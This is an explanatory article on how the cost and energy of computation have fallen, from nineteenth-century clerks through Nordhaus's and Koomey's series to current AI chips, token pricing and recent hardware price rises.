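# The falling cost of computation and what it means for the cost of AI-driven production

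## What a calculation costs, and how the cost is measured

The cost of computation is the money, energy and time people spend to get arithmetic done. For most of history arithmetic was office work, and its cost was mainly wages. Machines took over the work in the twentieth century, and the cost per calculation has since fallen by many orders of magnitude. That fall has a new importance because an artificial intelligence (AI) model is, physically, a very long series of multiplications and additions, and companies now sell the results as text, program code and advice. Whether cheap arithmetic makes those results and the goods people produce with them cheap depends a good deal on which cost one means.

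### One sum, four costs

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist Nordhaus (2007) allows a person seven seconds for an addition the size of 48,215 + 37,906, as part of his unit of manual calculation. He also had a colleague time a trillion such additions on an ordinary Dell personal computer. They took 315 seconds, or about a third of a billionth of a second each, which makes the computer about 22 billion times faster than the person.

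Energy per calculation is a separate measure. A person at a desk gives off roughly 100 watts of heat, so a clerk who takes seven seconds to do an addition uses about 700 joules. If the computer also drew 100 watts, each of its additions took about 30 billionths of a joule. The ratio is again 22 billion, but only because the two wattages are the same.

If the clerk is paid $18 an hour, the sum costs 3.5 cents. If the computer costs ten cents an hour to own, it does a trillion sums in 315 seconds for less than one cent. The computer's advantage in cost is therefore about 4 trillion to one. This is 180 times its advantage in time, because the clerk costs 180 times as much per hour.

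The fourth quantity is money per useful result, or cost per accepted result. It includes the cost of failed attempts and checking. A shopkeeper's ledger total can be added correctly and still be useless because someone copied a figure wrongly, and an AI model's output can also be unusable. Suppose an AI model drafts a contract clause for 10 cents, a lawyer's assistant spends $2 of working time checking each draft, and half the drafts pass. One usable clause then costs ($0.10 + $2.00) / 0.5 = $4.20. Free computation would lower this to $4.00.

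These quantities often move together, but they don't have to. A chip that runs at a higher clock speed needs a higher voltage, and the energy of each operation rises with the square of the voltage. At a very low clock speed, each operation takes longer, so the power the chip draws just by being switched on adds more energy to each one. Energy per operation is therefore lowest at a speed in between, and running the chip faster than that gives the answer sooner but uses more energy. In *Pagoda* (2025), a study of small AI processors, energy per operation was lowest at a middle clock speed of 0.7 gigahertz.

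### The cost formula

Cost per calculation means all the money that goes into equipment, energy and labour over some period, divided by the calculations done in that period. For one year:

*c* = (*A* + *P* × PUE × *h* × *p* + *L*) / *N*

Here *A* is the annualised capital cost, *P* the computers' average power draw in kilowatts, *h* the number of hours they are switched on in the year, *p* the price of a kilowatt-hour, *L* the year's labour cost and *N* the number of calculations. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, accounts for the electricity a data centre uses on things other than computing.

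Annualised capital cost spreads the purchase price of a machine over its working life, with interest on the money tied up in it. The usual method is to multiply the price by a capital recovery factor, *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ), where *r* is the yearly interest rate and *n* is the machine's life in years. At 8% over five years the factor is about 0.25, so a $10,000 machine costs about $2,500 a year, compared with $2,000 without interest.

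Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, uses factors of 0.24 for servers and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. The assumed life is partly a guess, and it greatly affects the yearly cost. In Epoch AI's model of one very large data centre, that cost is about $7 billion if the computing equipment lasts seven years and $13 billion if it lasts three. Nordhaus uses a simpler rule, charging 10% a year for interest and 10% for depreciation, and assumes 2,000 hours of use a year, roughly what an office worker works. A $1,000 computer then costs $200 a year, or ten cents an hour, the figure used in the example of the clerk. Electricity would add about a cent an hour.

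ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators* (2026) defines power usage effectiveness (PUE) as a data centre's total energy use over twelve continuous months divided by the energy use of its computing equipment over the same months. At a PUE of 1.5, the operator buys another half kilowatt-hour for cooling, power conversion and other overhead for every kilowatt-hour the computers use. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an average of 1.52 across the sites in its yearly survey, or 1.36 when larger sites are given more weight. PUE doesn't measure whether the computers do useful work, since an idle server's electricity counts as computing energy too.

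This example applies the formula to invented numbers. The $10,000 machine draws 1 kilowatt, is on for 8,000 hours a year, and does 100 trillion calculations a second when busy. PUE is 1.25, electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, and the machine's share of the technicians' wages is $500. In the second column, the machine is busy only a fifth of the time and draws a fifth of its full power when idle.

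| | Always busy | Busy 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised capital cost | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Electricity | $1,000 | $360 |
| Labour | $500 | $500 |
| Total for the year | $4,000 | $3,360 |
| Calculations | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 5.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Cost per 10¹⁸ calculations | $1.39 | $5.83 |

Idle time cuts the total cost by 16% but cuts output by 80%, so each calculation costs about four times as much. Most of the increase comes from the capital cost, which the owner pays whether or not the machine is working. Electricity per calculation also rises by 80%, because the machine draws power while idle.

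Both 20% figures come from *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), which assumes that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power and that servers answering users' requests will run at 20% utilisation in 2030. Utilisation here means average computing intensity as a share of the maximum. For servers that build new models, the report assumes 80%. The gap makes sense because people send requests at certain hours, and an operator who wants to answer promptly must own enough machines for the busiest hour. These figures are uncertain. Smith and colleagues rely on industry experts, have almost no measurements of utilisation to check the experts' estimates against, and assumed 40% utilisation for servers answering requests in their previous edition. Some experts also told them that idle power might reach 50% of rated power where operators keep servers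 ready for instant replies.

"Utilisation" can refer to power drawn as well as arithmetic done. Epoch AI uses 71% in its data-centre model, multiplying a site's power capacity by that figure to get its electricity use. The 71% therefore doesn't contradict the 20%, which describes arithmetic.

### Which calculation?

The denominator, *N*, depends on what counts as one calculation, because calculations differ in size. AI engineers count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers that a chip stores as a few significant digits and an exponent. They measure speed in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. A number's precision is the number of bits, or binary digits, used to store it. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less energy.

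A chip can perform far more operations per second when each number uses fewer bits. According to *Exploiting Parallelism for Fast Feynman Diagrammatics* (2025), a physics paper, one version of NVIDIA's H100 AI chip reaches 0.15 trillion FLOP/s per watt with 64-bit numbers and 8.35 trillion with 8-bit numbers, 56 times as many. In preliminary specifications for a newer chip, NVIDIA lists a peak of 33 trillion FLOP/s at 64 bits and 35,000 trillion at 4 bits. A chart that switched from 64-bit to 4-bit operations could therefore show about a thousandfold gain for the same chip.

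A 4-bit operation is hardly a calculation in the clerk's sense, because a five-digit whole number takes up to 17 bits and four bits can distinguish only 16 values. AI models can work with numbers this coarse, and *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes how demand from AI has driven the move to formats of 8, 6 and even 4 bits. These formats make AI computation cheaper, but a bank could not keep its accounts in them.

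The peak speed on a manufacturer's data sheet can also mislead, because it assumes that every circuit is busy at every moment, and real programs fall short of that. A common measure is model FLOPs utilisation, which is the rate at which a chip performs the operations a model strictly needs, divided by the chip's peak rate. Patel and Nishball (2025) use it in *h100 vs gb200 nvl72 training benchmarks* for tests on more than 2,000 H100s.

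Even a busy chip may be doing unnecessary work. AI chips multiply tables of numbers in blocks of fixed size, and when there are too few requests to fill a block, the software pads it with zeros. In *TokenJoule*, Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026) counted the operations that an older chip, the A100, carried out while running a small language model. With few requests at a time, the chip carried out up to 64 operations for each useful one.

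Fetching numbers from memory also takes energy. Karfakis and colleagues use published measurements for the A100: 0.70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for one 16-bit operation in the chip's matrix circuits, and about 105 picojoules to bring one byte from the main memory. A 16-bit number is two bytes, so fetching it takes about 300 times the energy of using it once. Arithmetic therefore takes very little of a program's energy if the program uses each number once, but much of it if the program uses each number hundreds of times before discarding it. Karfakis and colleagues found runs on the same type of chip that took the same time to within 10% but differed 6.6-fold in energy, so no single figure for "energy per calculation" covers both.

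### Prices and growth rates

Comparisons across years need real prices, which are corrected for general inflation. If a computer's price stays at $1,000 while prices in general double, its real price halves. Nordhaus also divides the price of computation by the wage, which gives the hours of work needed to pay for a calculation. Wages have risen faster than prices over the long run, so the fall is larger by this measure, which is better for comparing a machine with a worker.

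Nordhaus states growth rates as logarithmic rates. A logarithmic rate *g* means that a quantity multiplies by *e*ᵍ each year, where *e* is about 2.718. This is close to ordinary percentage growth when rates are small, but differs a lot at the rates usual in computing. Nordhaus estimates that after 1980 the cost of computation fell at a logarithmic rate of 64% a year. Performance per dollar, the amount of computing that a dollar buys, therefore grew by a factor of *e*⁰·⁶⁴, or about 1.9, each year, and the price fell by 1 − 1/1.9, or about 47%. A quantity growing at a steady logarithmic rate doubles every 0.693/*g* years, which in this case is 13 months.

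| Logarithmic rate per year | Performance per dollar multiplies by | Price falls by | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.03 | 3% | 23 years |
| 20% | 1.22 | 18% | 3.5 years |
| 37% | 1.45 | 31% | 1.9 years |
| 64% | 1.90 | 47% | 1.1 years |

Misreading a logarithmic rate causes an error that compounds every year. Over ten years, a logarithmic growth rate of 64% a year multiplies performance per dollar by about 600. Reading it as ordinary growth of 64% a year gives a factor of 140, and reading it as a price cut of 64% a year gives 27,000. Economists still use logarithmic rates because they can be added across years, and because a rise in performance per dollar and the matching fall in price have the same size.

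### From calculations to answers

AI companies use computation to train models and to run them. In training, software runs through huge amounts of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference. Training is a large expense that comes before the first sale, while inference adds a cost with every request. Companies measure and charge for inference in tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words. They usually quote a price per million tokens, with a higher rate for tokens the model produces than for those the customer sends.

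A token is not a fixed unit either, because each model family divides text differently. In *Switchcraft*'s (2026) tests, the same requests came to twice as many input tokens for one model as for OpenAI's GPT models. More important, many models now produce long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens too. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning accounted for a median of 94.7% of spending on generated tokens.

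A model that charges less per token can therefore cost more per answer. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash the same competition problem about lottery odds, and both answered correctly. GPT-5.2 charged $14 per million output tokens and produced 1,023 tokens, for a cost of 1.4 cents. Gemini 3 Flash charged $3 per million but produced 12,335 tokens, for a cost of 3.7 cents. Across eight models and nine sets of tasks, the model with the lower list price cost more in 21.8% of comparisons. In the paper's revised version, which uses twelve sets of tasks, the share is 32%. List prices still predict which model will be cheaper better than chance, but they don't account for how many tokens each model uses to reach an answer.

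The argument that cheap computation will make production cheap joins five claims, and the cost in question changes along the way:

1. Calculations have become cheaper, in money and in energy.
2. They will go on becoming cheaper even if energy prices rise.
3. AI turns calculations into useful answers at a falling price. The relevant price is the one at constant quality: what a fixed level of performance costs from whichever model offers it most cheaply.
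4. Those answers cost less than human work, counting failed attempts and checking.
5. Goods made with them therefore become cheap.

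## The fall in time and money from clerks with paper to microprocessors

Nordhaus's 2007 study follows the cost of computation from the clerks of 1850 to the personal computers of 2006, using 253 devices for which he could find at least basic figures on price and performance. In 1850 people did nearly all their arithmetic by hand, and by his count workshops had made only about 110 calculating machines. The first to sell in any numbers was the arithmometer, which Thomas de Colmar patented in 1820. It was as big as an upright piano, and its main users were insurance companies and scientists. Nordhaus tried a variant of it and gave up after an hour without completing an addition. Sales of calculators rose sharply only in the 1890s, but by 1920 manufacturers had made about 910,000.

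### Clerks, calculators and an abacus

In 1909 the Burroughs Adding Machine Company published a comparison of a clerk earning eight dollars a week working by hand and then with one of its machines. Listing and adding a long column of figures took nine minutes by hand and a minute and a half with the machine. Although Burroughs was advertising its own product, it reported only a sixfold gain in speed. Cost fell by less, because the employer had to pay for the machine as well as the clerk.

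Thirty-seven years later, an electric calculator could still lose to an abacus. In November 1946 the US Army newspaper *Stars and Stripes* staged a contest in Tokyo between Private Thomas Wood, the most expert electric calculator operator in Japan, and Kiyoshi Matsuzaki, an abacus champion from the postal ministry's savings bureau. According to Kojima's *The Japanese Abacus, Its Use and Theory*, Matsuzaki added fifty numbers of three to six digits in about 75 seconds, while Wood took about two minutes. Matsuzaki also won at subtraction, division and a set of mixed problems, and lost only at multiplication.

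Nordhaus calculates from the addition times that a champion with an abacus had about four and a half times the computing power of a person with a pencil. Ordinary users gained much less. He estimates from Japanese licensing examinations of the 1950s that an abacus user at the lowest grade was about 10% faster than a person working by hand.

Wood and Matsuzaki both had to enter every digit by hand, and a better mechanism inside the calculator could not have changed that. Punched cards reduced this work because a clerk could punch the data once and a machine could then read the cards repeatedly. Herman Hollerith's tabulator, built for the American census, could only count, but in an official test in 1889 it processed 10,491 cards in five and a half hours, or about one every two seconds.

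### One scale for a clerk and a PC

Nordhaus compares these devices with a modern computer by using the speed of manual calculation as a common unit, set at one. This unit includes the seven-second addition and multiplying two five-digit numbers in 80 seconds.

For devices up to about 1944 he relies mainly on how long they took to add. Many of them could not multiply at all, so he assumes that their operators multiplied by adding repeatedly. A formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec puts such times on a scale that also suits later machines:

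*power* = (6 + log₂ *m* + *w*/2) / ((7*a* + *b*)/8)

Here *m* is the size of the machine's memory, *w* the number of bits in each number it handles, *a* the time for one addition and *b* the time for one multiplication. The denominator is the average time per operation in a mix of seven additions to one multiplication. For Nordhaus's manual worker, the average is (7 × 7 + 80)/8, or about 16 seconds. The numerator increases with the length of the numbers and the size of the memory.

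For machines from the mid-1940s into the 1970s, Nordhaus uses a similar formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation. Knight also counted the time spent getting data in and out, and fitted his formula to the performance of real machines. For later computers, Nordhaus uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programs that testers time on different machines.

He links new scores to old ones through a reference machine, the VAX-11/780 minicomputer, which he estimates has about 150 million times the computing power of a person. A later computer that runs the benchmark programs a thousand times as fast as the VAX therefore scores 150 billion. An error in one link in this chain carries over into every later score.

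Nordhaus calculates the hourly cost by spreading a flat yearly charge for capital over 2,000 hours of use and adding operating costs. The 2,000-hour assumption is crude, particularly for computers that run all night. A machine used for all 8,760 hours of the year has less than a quarter of the capital cost per hour. But the assumption matters little across a century and a half, because at the pace of progress after 1980, costs fell by the same proportion in a little over two years.

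The early performance data are a bigger problem. Nordhaus has figures for 32 technologies from before 1940, but he considers both the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates for early machines differ by as much as a factor of three.

### The size of the fall

| From manual calculation in 1850 to 2006 | Improvement | Logarithmic rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2.05 trillion times | 18.3% |
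| Real price of a calculation | 7.1 trillion times cheaper | 19.1% |
| Price of a calculation relative to wages | 73 trillion times cheaper | 20.6% |

The real price of computation fell by a larger factor than speed rose because, after inflation, an hour of a computer's time in 2006 cost less than a third as much as an hour of a clerk's time in 1850. Relative to wages, the price fell about ten times further, because real hourly pay rose about tenfold over the same period.

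A million units of computation is a million seconds of work for one person, or 278 hours. In 1850 that work cost around $500 in 2006 dollars. By 2006 a computer did it for about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ dollars, which is less than a ten-billionth of a dollar. But at 2006 wages, a clerk's 278 hours would have cost about $5,000, which is what an employer saved by using the computer. Wages are therefore a better measure than general prices when computers replace labour. Nordhaus also prefers wages for the technical reason that the general price index includes computer prices, so dividing by it partly compares computer prices with themselves.

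Cheaper arithmetic led people to use vastly more of it. Nordhaus estimates that for every hour Americans worked in 1900, about a thousandth of a unit of computing power was available. By the middle of the century it was about one unit, and by 2005 about a trillion. He warns that welfare did not rise in proportion. As computation gets cheaper, people put it to less valuable uses, and for decades computers were a tiny part of the economy. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of the American capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000.

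### The break around 1944

The average of 19% a year over 156 years covers two very different eras. Nordhaus fitted a separate trend to the real price of computing power for each decade after 1945.

| Period | Logarithmic rate of decline per year | Price falls each year by |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 36% |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 35% |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 30% |
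| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 19% |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 52% |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 46% |

The rate of decline before 1945 is too low to distinguish from zero in his data. When he compares typical machines of each era instead, he finds a decline of 1% to 4% a year up to the 1930s, about the same as in the rest of the economy. His statistical test puts the break at 1944, although neighbouring years fit almost as well.

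Compounding the decade rates from 1945 to 2006 gives a roughly 3-trillion-fold fall in cost. Nordhaus's two broader rates, 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64% a year after 1980, compound to a fall of about 7-trillion-fold. Either way, nearly all of the fall since 1850 happened after 1945.

The timing matches the changes in technology. Electric relays and then vacuum tubes replaced wheels and levers, so a machine no longer had to move metal parts to carry a digit. The stored program mattered at least as much. Keying by hand had slowed both the Burroughs clerk and Private Wood, but a computer that reads its next instruction from its own memory doesn't have to wait for someone to press a key.

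Progress slowed in the 1960s and 1970s, but Nordhaus could not establish when the slowdown happened or why. Even in the slow decade, progress was fast compared with other goods. Relative to wages, the price of computing power fell by 47% a year over the six decades after the Second World War, while the price of electricity fell by 6% a year in the half-century after it came into use.

### Moore's law

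People often credit the fall to Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a given area of chip had doubled every year since the invention of the integrated circuit. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon that holds many transistors, which are tiny electronic switches. Moore later expected slower growth. Nordhaus gives the revised forecast as a doubling every 18 months, or a logarithmic rate of 46% a year. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) plots it as a doubling every two years, or 35%.

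Moore counted transistors, and that count is only indirectly related to speed and price. When manufacturers shrink transistors, they can fit more of them on the same silicon, so each one costs less. For decades, smaller transistors also switched faster.

The cost of computation was falling before Moore's law. On Nordhaus's rates, computation became about 6,000 times cheaper between 1945 and 1965, when machines ran on relays, vacuum tubes and the first transistors. From 1982 to 2001, computing power grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law would imply. Chip density was therefore one cause among several, along with better designs and the earlier changes of technology.

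### How far to trust the trillions

Nordhaus worried that his chain of measures might have drifted, so he checked it against actual arithmetic. A Dell PC took 315 seconds to do a trillion additions and 60 seconds to do 100 billion multiplications. Putting both times into Moravec's formula gives the PC 470 billion times the computing power of a person. The chained index gives 410 billion, so the chain does not seem to have drifted much.

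However, the PC was only about 22 billion times faster than a person at addition, and roughly 50 billion times faster with multiplication mixed in as Moravec's formula prescribes. The remaining factor of about ten comes from the formula's numerator, which gives credit for memory and longer numbers. That credit is reasonable for a scientist or an engineer, but for a shopkeeper who only wants to add up five-digit numbers, the index overstates the PC's advantage nearly twentyfold. Even after this correction, the fall is still by a factor of hundreds of billions.

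Another difficulty is that the tasks keep changing. The 1909 clerk added a column of figures, while SPEC CPU2000, the benchmark Nordhaus uses for recent machines, includes chess, word processing and quantum chromodynamics, a branch of particle physics. Nobody weights these tasks by how much they matter to the economy. heise online's *Most important server CPU benchmark gets an update after 9 years* describes a 2026 edition of the benchmark that drops video encoding and 3D rendering and adds database software.

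The measured rate of improvement depends on the benchmark. On the same 30 PCs from 1998 and 1999, Nordhaus found that performance per dollar improved by 24% a year on one popular benchmark and 38% on another. From 1992 to 2002, performance per constant dollar rose by 52% a year on a benchmark built around ordinary PC use and 62% on his own index, a gap that grows to a factor of 2.7 over ten years. Nordhaus nevertheless thinks his index probably understates the long-run fall in cost, since much of what a PC does today was impossible at any price in 1900. That argument is persuasive only for someone who wants the new tasks done.

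Nordhaus leaves out both the cost and the contribution of software and data transmission. Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time?*, a blog post, adds that measures like his also neglect data storage and input and output, which make up most of the cost of some systems. The post cites an index by the economist Robert Gordon in which the quality-adjusted price of mainframes fell 922-fold between 1951 and 1983. Nordhaus's rates for the same years compound to a fall of about 90,000-fold. Part of the gap comes from the different mix of machines, but mainframes also included tape drives and card readers, and there is no reason to expect those to have become cheaper as fast as arithmetic.

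Official statistics show a slower fall too. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates that the real price of computers and related equipment fell at a logarithmic rate of 18.7% a year from 1969 to 2004. Nordhaus's index falls at 50.7% a year over nearly the same period. At the official rate, computers become about 700 times cheaper over 35 years, while at Nordhaus's rate computing power becomes about 50 million times cheaper. Academic estimates for personal computers in the 1990s lie in between, at 37% to 38% a year.

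Government statisticians mostly track computer prices with hedonic indexes. They estimate how much buyers pay for each feature of a computer, such as memory or disk size, and use this to work out what an unchanged machine would have cost. Nordhaus objects that these indexes price components when they should measure what the computer can do. One official formula for desktop PCs used clock speed as its only direct proxy for performance and included no benchmark results.

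His other explanation is that a computer now does much more than compute. In late 2005 a Dell desktop cost $809, including $218 for the processor. The rest went on the disk drives, case, software and other parts, and he doubts their prices fell as fast. He calls this the more important reason, but judging by his own arithmetic, it probably isn't. If computation was the whole of a computer's price in 1965 and a quarter of it in 2005, leaving out the other parts raises the yearly decline only from 45% to 48%. Most of the gap must then come from how the two methods measure quality. The official figures may well be the better guide to the price of a complete office computer, but they are a poor guide to the price of a calculation.

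Other long-run series agree with Nordhaus more closely. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares several and finds that the number of instructions per second a dollar buys has grown tenfold about every five years since the 1940s, or 46% a year in logarithmic terms. For floating-point operations, the growth is tenfold every 7.7 years, or 30% a year. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because some of these series, including Nordhaus's, use the same data from Moravec.

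An earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), gives some idea of how much Nordhaus's own choices affect the results. In it, he allowed a person ten seconds for an addition and set depreciation at 20% a year instead of 10%. He found a 600-billion-fold fall in the real price up to 2002, and four more years at the pace of the time would bring that close to the 7 trillion of the final version. The estimated rise in computing power changed more between versions, from 75 billion-fold in the draft to 2 trillion-fold in the published study, and four years of progress explain only a small part of the difference. In the draft, Nordhaus adapts a remark by Gordon that "in this area economics is a one-digit science". For computing power, the first digit of the estimate is doubtful, although the number of zeros is roughly right.

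### The slower fall since 2005

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, extended his series to 2014 and reported that cost had fallen 53% a year since 1940. His chart fits that number only if it is the yearly gain in performance per dollar, which means the price fell about 35% a year. He allowed that improvement in chips might have slowed in the last decade, but thought cloud computing, clusters of machines and better software had made up for it in many uses.

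Coyle and Hampton matched SPEC scores for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, with inflation-adjusted prices. To link three generations of the benchmark, they used machines tested on more than one generation, much as Nordhaus had used the VAX. They then fitted separate trends for 2000–2005, 2005–2015 and 2015–2022.

Their rates need converting before anyone compares them with Nordhaus's, because they use logarithms to base 10. Their average rate of 19.5% for 2000–2005 looks like less than half of Nordhaus's 45.1% for 1945–1955, but the two are almost the same speed. In ordinary percentages, the yearly falls are:

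| Type of work | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-number arithmetic, many tasks at once | 44% | 22% | 11% |
| Whole-number arithmetic, one task | 22% | 13% | 5% |
| Floating-point arithmetic, many tasks at once | 45% | 21% | 9% |
| Floating-point arithmetic, one task | 30% | 17% | rises 15% |
| Average of the four | 36% | 19% | 3% |
| Official US price index for chips | 6% | 5% | 3% |

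In Coyle and Hampton's estimates, the average yearly fall in the cost of computation halved after 2005, and the change is statistically significant for three of the four kinds of work. This contradicts their abstract, where they conclude that the decline slowed after the mid-2010s "but not earlier". The fall was still rapid until 2015, though, and much faster than the official index showed.

The 3% average for 2015–2022 also needs care, because the odd result for single floating-point tasks lowers it. Without that result, the average fall is about 9% a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy scientific computing pushed up the price of chips suited to that work, with pandemic shortages raising it further. From 2000 to 2022, the cost of computation on CPUs fell roughly a hundredfold, whereas Nordhaus's series fell about ten-thousandfold between 1990 and 2010.

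Heat caused much of the slowdown. Until about 2004, engineers could pack more transistors onto a chip without increasing the power it drew. After that they could not, and clock speeds stalled. Clock speeds have risen by a factor of two or three in the last 20 years, according to *Sustainable Computing in an Era of Rising Hardware Costs*, Atzori, Fisk and Girone's slides for a May 2026 talk at the physics laboratory CERN. Before 2005 they could rise a hundredfold in 15 years.

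Manufacturers began putting several processors, called cores, on each chip. This helps a bank processing a million separate payments, but it helps much less with a program whose steps each depend on the one before, which is why the rows for many tasks at once fall faster than the rows for one task. Graphics processors, the chips that AI mostly runs on, have many more cores, and their cost per operation kept falling faster than that of CPUs after 2015.

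Atzori and colleagues estimate that CPUs are now improving by about 15% a year, but hardware prices have risen. Companies building AI data centres have been buying up the world's memory chips, and memory prices rose about fivefold in six months. At the Flatiron Institute, a research centre in New York, the price of a CPU server for scientific work rose from $32,000 to $95,000 in a year. The price of one of its equipment orders rose from $6.5 million in September 2025 to $13 million in February and $19 million three weeks later.

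If chips improve by 15% a year, they take nearly eight years to make up for a tripling in price. Few buyers will have fared as badly as Flatiron, whose servers need a lot of memory, but the increase is widespread. In its *dedicated servers pricing update h2 2026*, the hosting company OVHcloud announced higher prices even for existing customers whose servers use the latest type of memory. US import prices for computers and semiconductors rose 26.5% in the year to October 2026, the largest rise since the series began in the 1990s, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US Imported Computer and Chip Prices Up a Record 26.5% in October* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026) reports that US consumer prices for computers and peripherals rose at an annualized rate of 25% in the three months to October.

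Atzori and colleagues describe three possible outcomes. AI investment could collapse and leave cheap computers for everyone else, it could accelerate and raise component prices further, or manufacturers could build new factories and prices could settle near their present level. The researchers already suggest keeping CPU servers for eight to ten years, up from the previously normal five or six.

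## The energy used per calculation, and how much further it can fall

If the clerk and Nordhaus's Dell PC both drew 100 watts, the clerk's seven-second addition took about 700 joules and the PC's about 32 billionths of a joule. The clerk's brain alone, which uses about 20 watts, would have used about 140 joules.

The energy a current AI chip uses per addition depends on the number format. The usual 16-bit floating-point format can't hold the result of 48,215 + 37,906 because its largest value is 65,504, so the fair comparison uses 32-bit numbers. Epoch AI lists NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chip, also called the B300, at 80 trillion 32-bit operations a second. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) gives its rated power as 1,100 watts. At that speed and power, each addition takes about 14 picojoules.

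| | Power | Additions per second | Energy per addition | Energy advantage over the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk, whole body | 100 W | 0.14 | 700 J | 1 |
| Clerk, brain only | 20 W | 0.14 | 140 J | 5 |
| PC of the early 2000s | 100 W | 3.2 billion | 32 billionths of a joule | 22 billion |
| B300 chip, 32-bit numbers | 1,100 W | 80 trillion | 14 trillionths of a joule | 51 trillion |

The PC draws the same power as the clerk, so it uses less energy per calculation only because it is faster. The B300's energy saving also comes from speed. It works 560 trillion times as fast as the clerk but draws 11 times as much power, so the clerk uses 51 trillion times as much energy per calculation.

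The electronic computers of the 1940s were far faster than people but also drew far more power, so at first they saved little energy per calculation. They used about 100 joules per operation, according to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of brain-inspired chips. That is within a factor of seven of the figure for the clerk, and close to the figure for the clerk's brain alone.

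A chip's rating also leaves out much of the energy behind each calculation. Less than half the power in an AI data centre goes to the AI chips, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026). He estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. The answer takes roughly 100 trillion calculations, so each one uses about 22 picojoules. NVIDIA's H100 chip is rated at 0.7 picojoules for a 16-bit operation, about a thirtieth as much.

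### Koomey's law

Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher at Stanford University, was planning to study computers' costs and energy use, but Nordhaus had already covered cost and performance. Koomey (2010), in *Assessing trends in the electrical efficiency of computation over time*, therefore concentrated on energy. He measured efficiency as the number of computations a machine does per kilowatt-hour at full load.

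Koomey took most of the performance figures from Nordhaus. He used only measured values for power. Some came from surveys that the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories published in the 1950s and 1960s, and some from old machines that he and others tested in Microsoft's archives, a national laboratory and his in-laws' basement. For portable computers, he subtracted the power used by the screen.

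From ENIAC, the American vacuum-tube computer of 1946, to the PCs of 2009, computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.6 years. Efficiency doubled faster among vacuum-tube machines, every 1.35 years, and jumped when transistors replaced the tubes. A single exponential trend accounted for 98% of the variation in the data.

Despite that close fit, efficiency improved more slowly after 2000. Koomey went back to the same data for *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* and found that the doubling time after 2000 was 2.6 years. He and Sam Naffziger of the chip maker AMD wrote in Electronic Design that efficiency had already risen more than ten-billion-fold by 2000. Nine slower years after such a rise barely affect the fit, but they matter a good deal for a forecast. Efficiency rises 76-fold in a decade if it doubles every 1.6 years, but only 14-fold if it doubles every 2.6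 years.

Supercomputers give a separate check, because their operators measure speed and power on a standard program that uses 64-bit numbers. The best result rose from 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in late 2013 to 65.4 billion in 2023, according to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025). That is also a doubling about every 2.6 years.

All these figures are for computers running at full load, which ordinary PCs do only 1% or 2% of the time. Koomey and Naffziger therefore also estimated efficiency in typical use. This measure doubled every 1.7 years for AMD's notebook chips between 2008 and 2016, mainly because designers cut the power that idle parts draw. On a standard server test, efficiency doubled every 2.9 years at full load and every 1.7 years at a typical light load.

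Cutting idle power can save electricity only until idle power reaches zero. At that point, the hypothetical machine in the first section, which is busy 20% of the time, would use 44% less electricity per calculation.

### Why smaller transistors used less energy

Nearly all current chips use CMOS circuits, in which a transistor's control terminal, the gate, acts as a small capacitor. To switch a gate from 0 to 1, the circuit connects it to a supply at voltage *V*. A charge of *CV* flows in, where *C* is the gate's capacitance, so the supply delivers *CV*² of energy. Half of this energy turns into heat in the circuit's resistance, and half is stored on the gate. To switch the gate back to 0, the circuit drains it to ground, and the stored half turns into heat as well.

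In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens if engineers shrink the transistor and cut the voltage in the same proportion. Suppose every length and the voltage fall by a factor of 1.4:

1. The gate's area halves, but its insulating layer also becomes 1.4 times thinner, so capacitance falls 1.4-fold.
2. The square of the voltage halves, so *CV*² falls about 2.7-fold.
3. The transistor switches 1.4 times as fast, so its power halves.
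4. Twice as many transistors fit on the same area, so the chip gives off no more heat than before.

Dennard scaling made each generation of chips faster and more efficient without making them hotter. Koomey dates its end to around 2000, a few years before clock speeds stalled.

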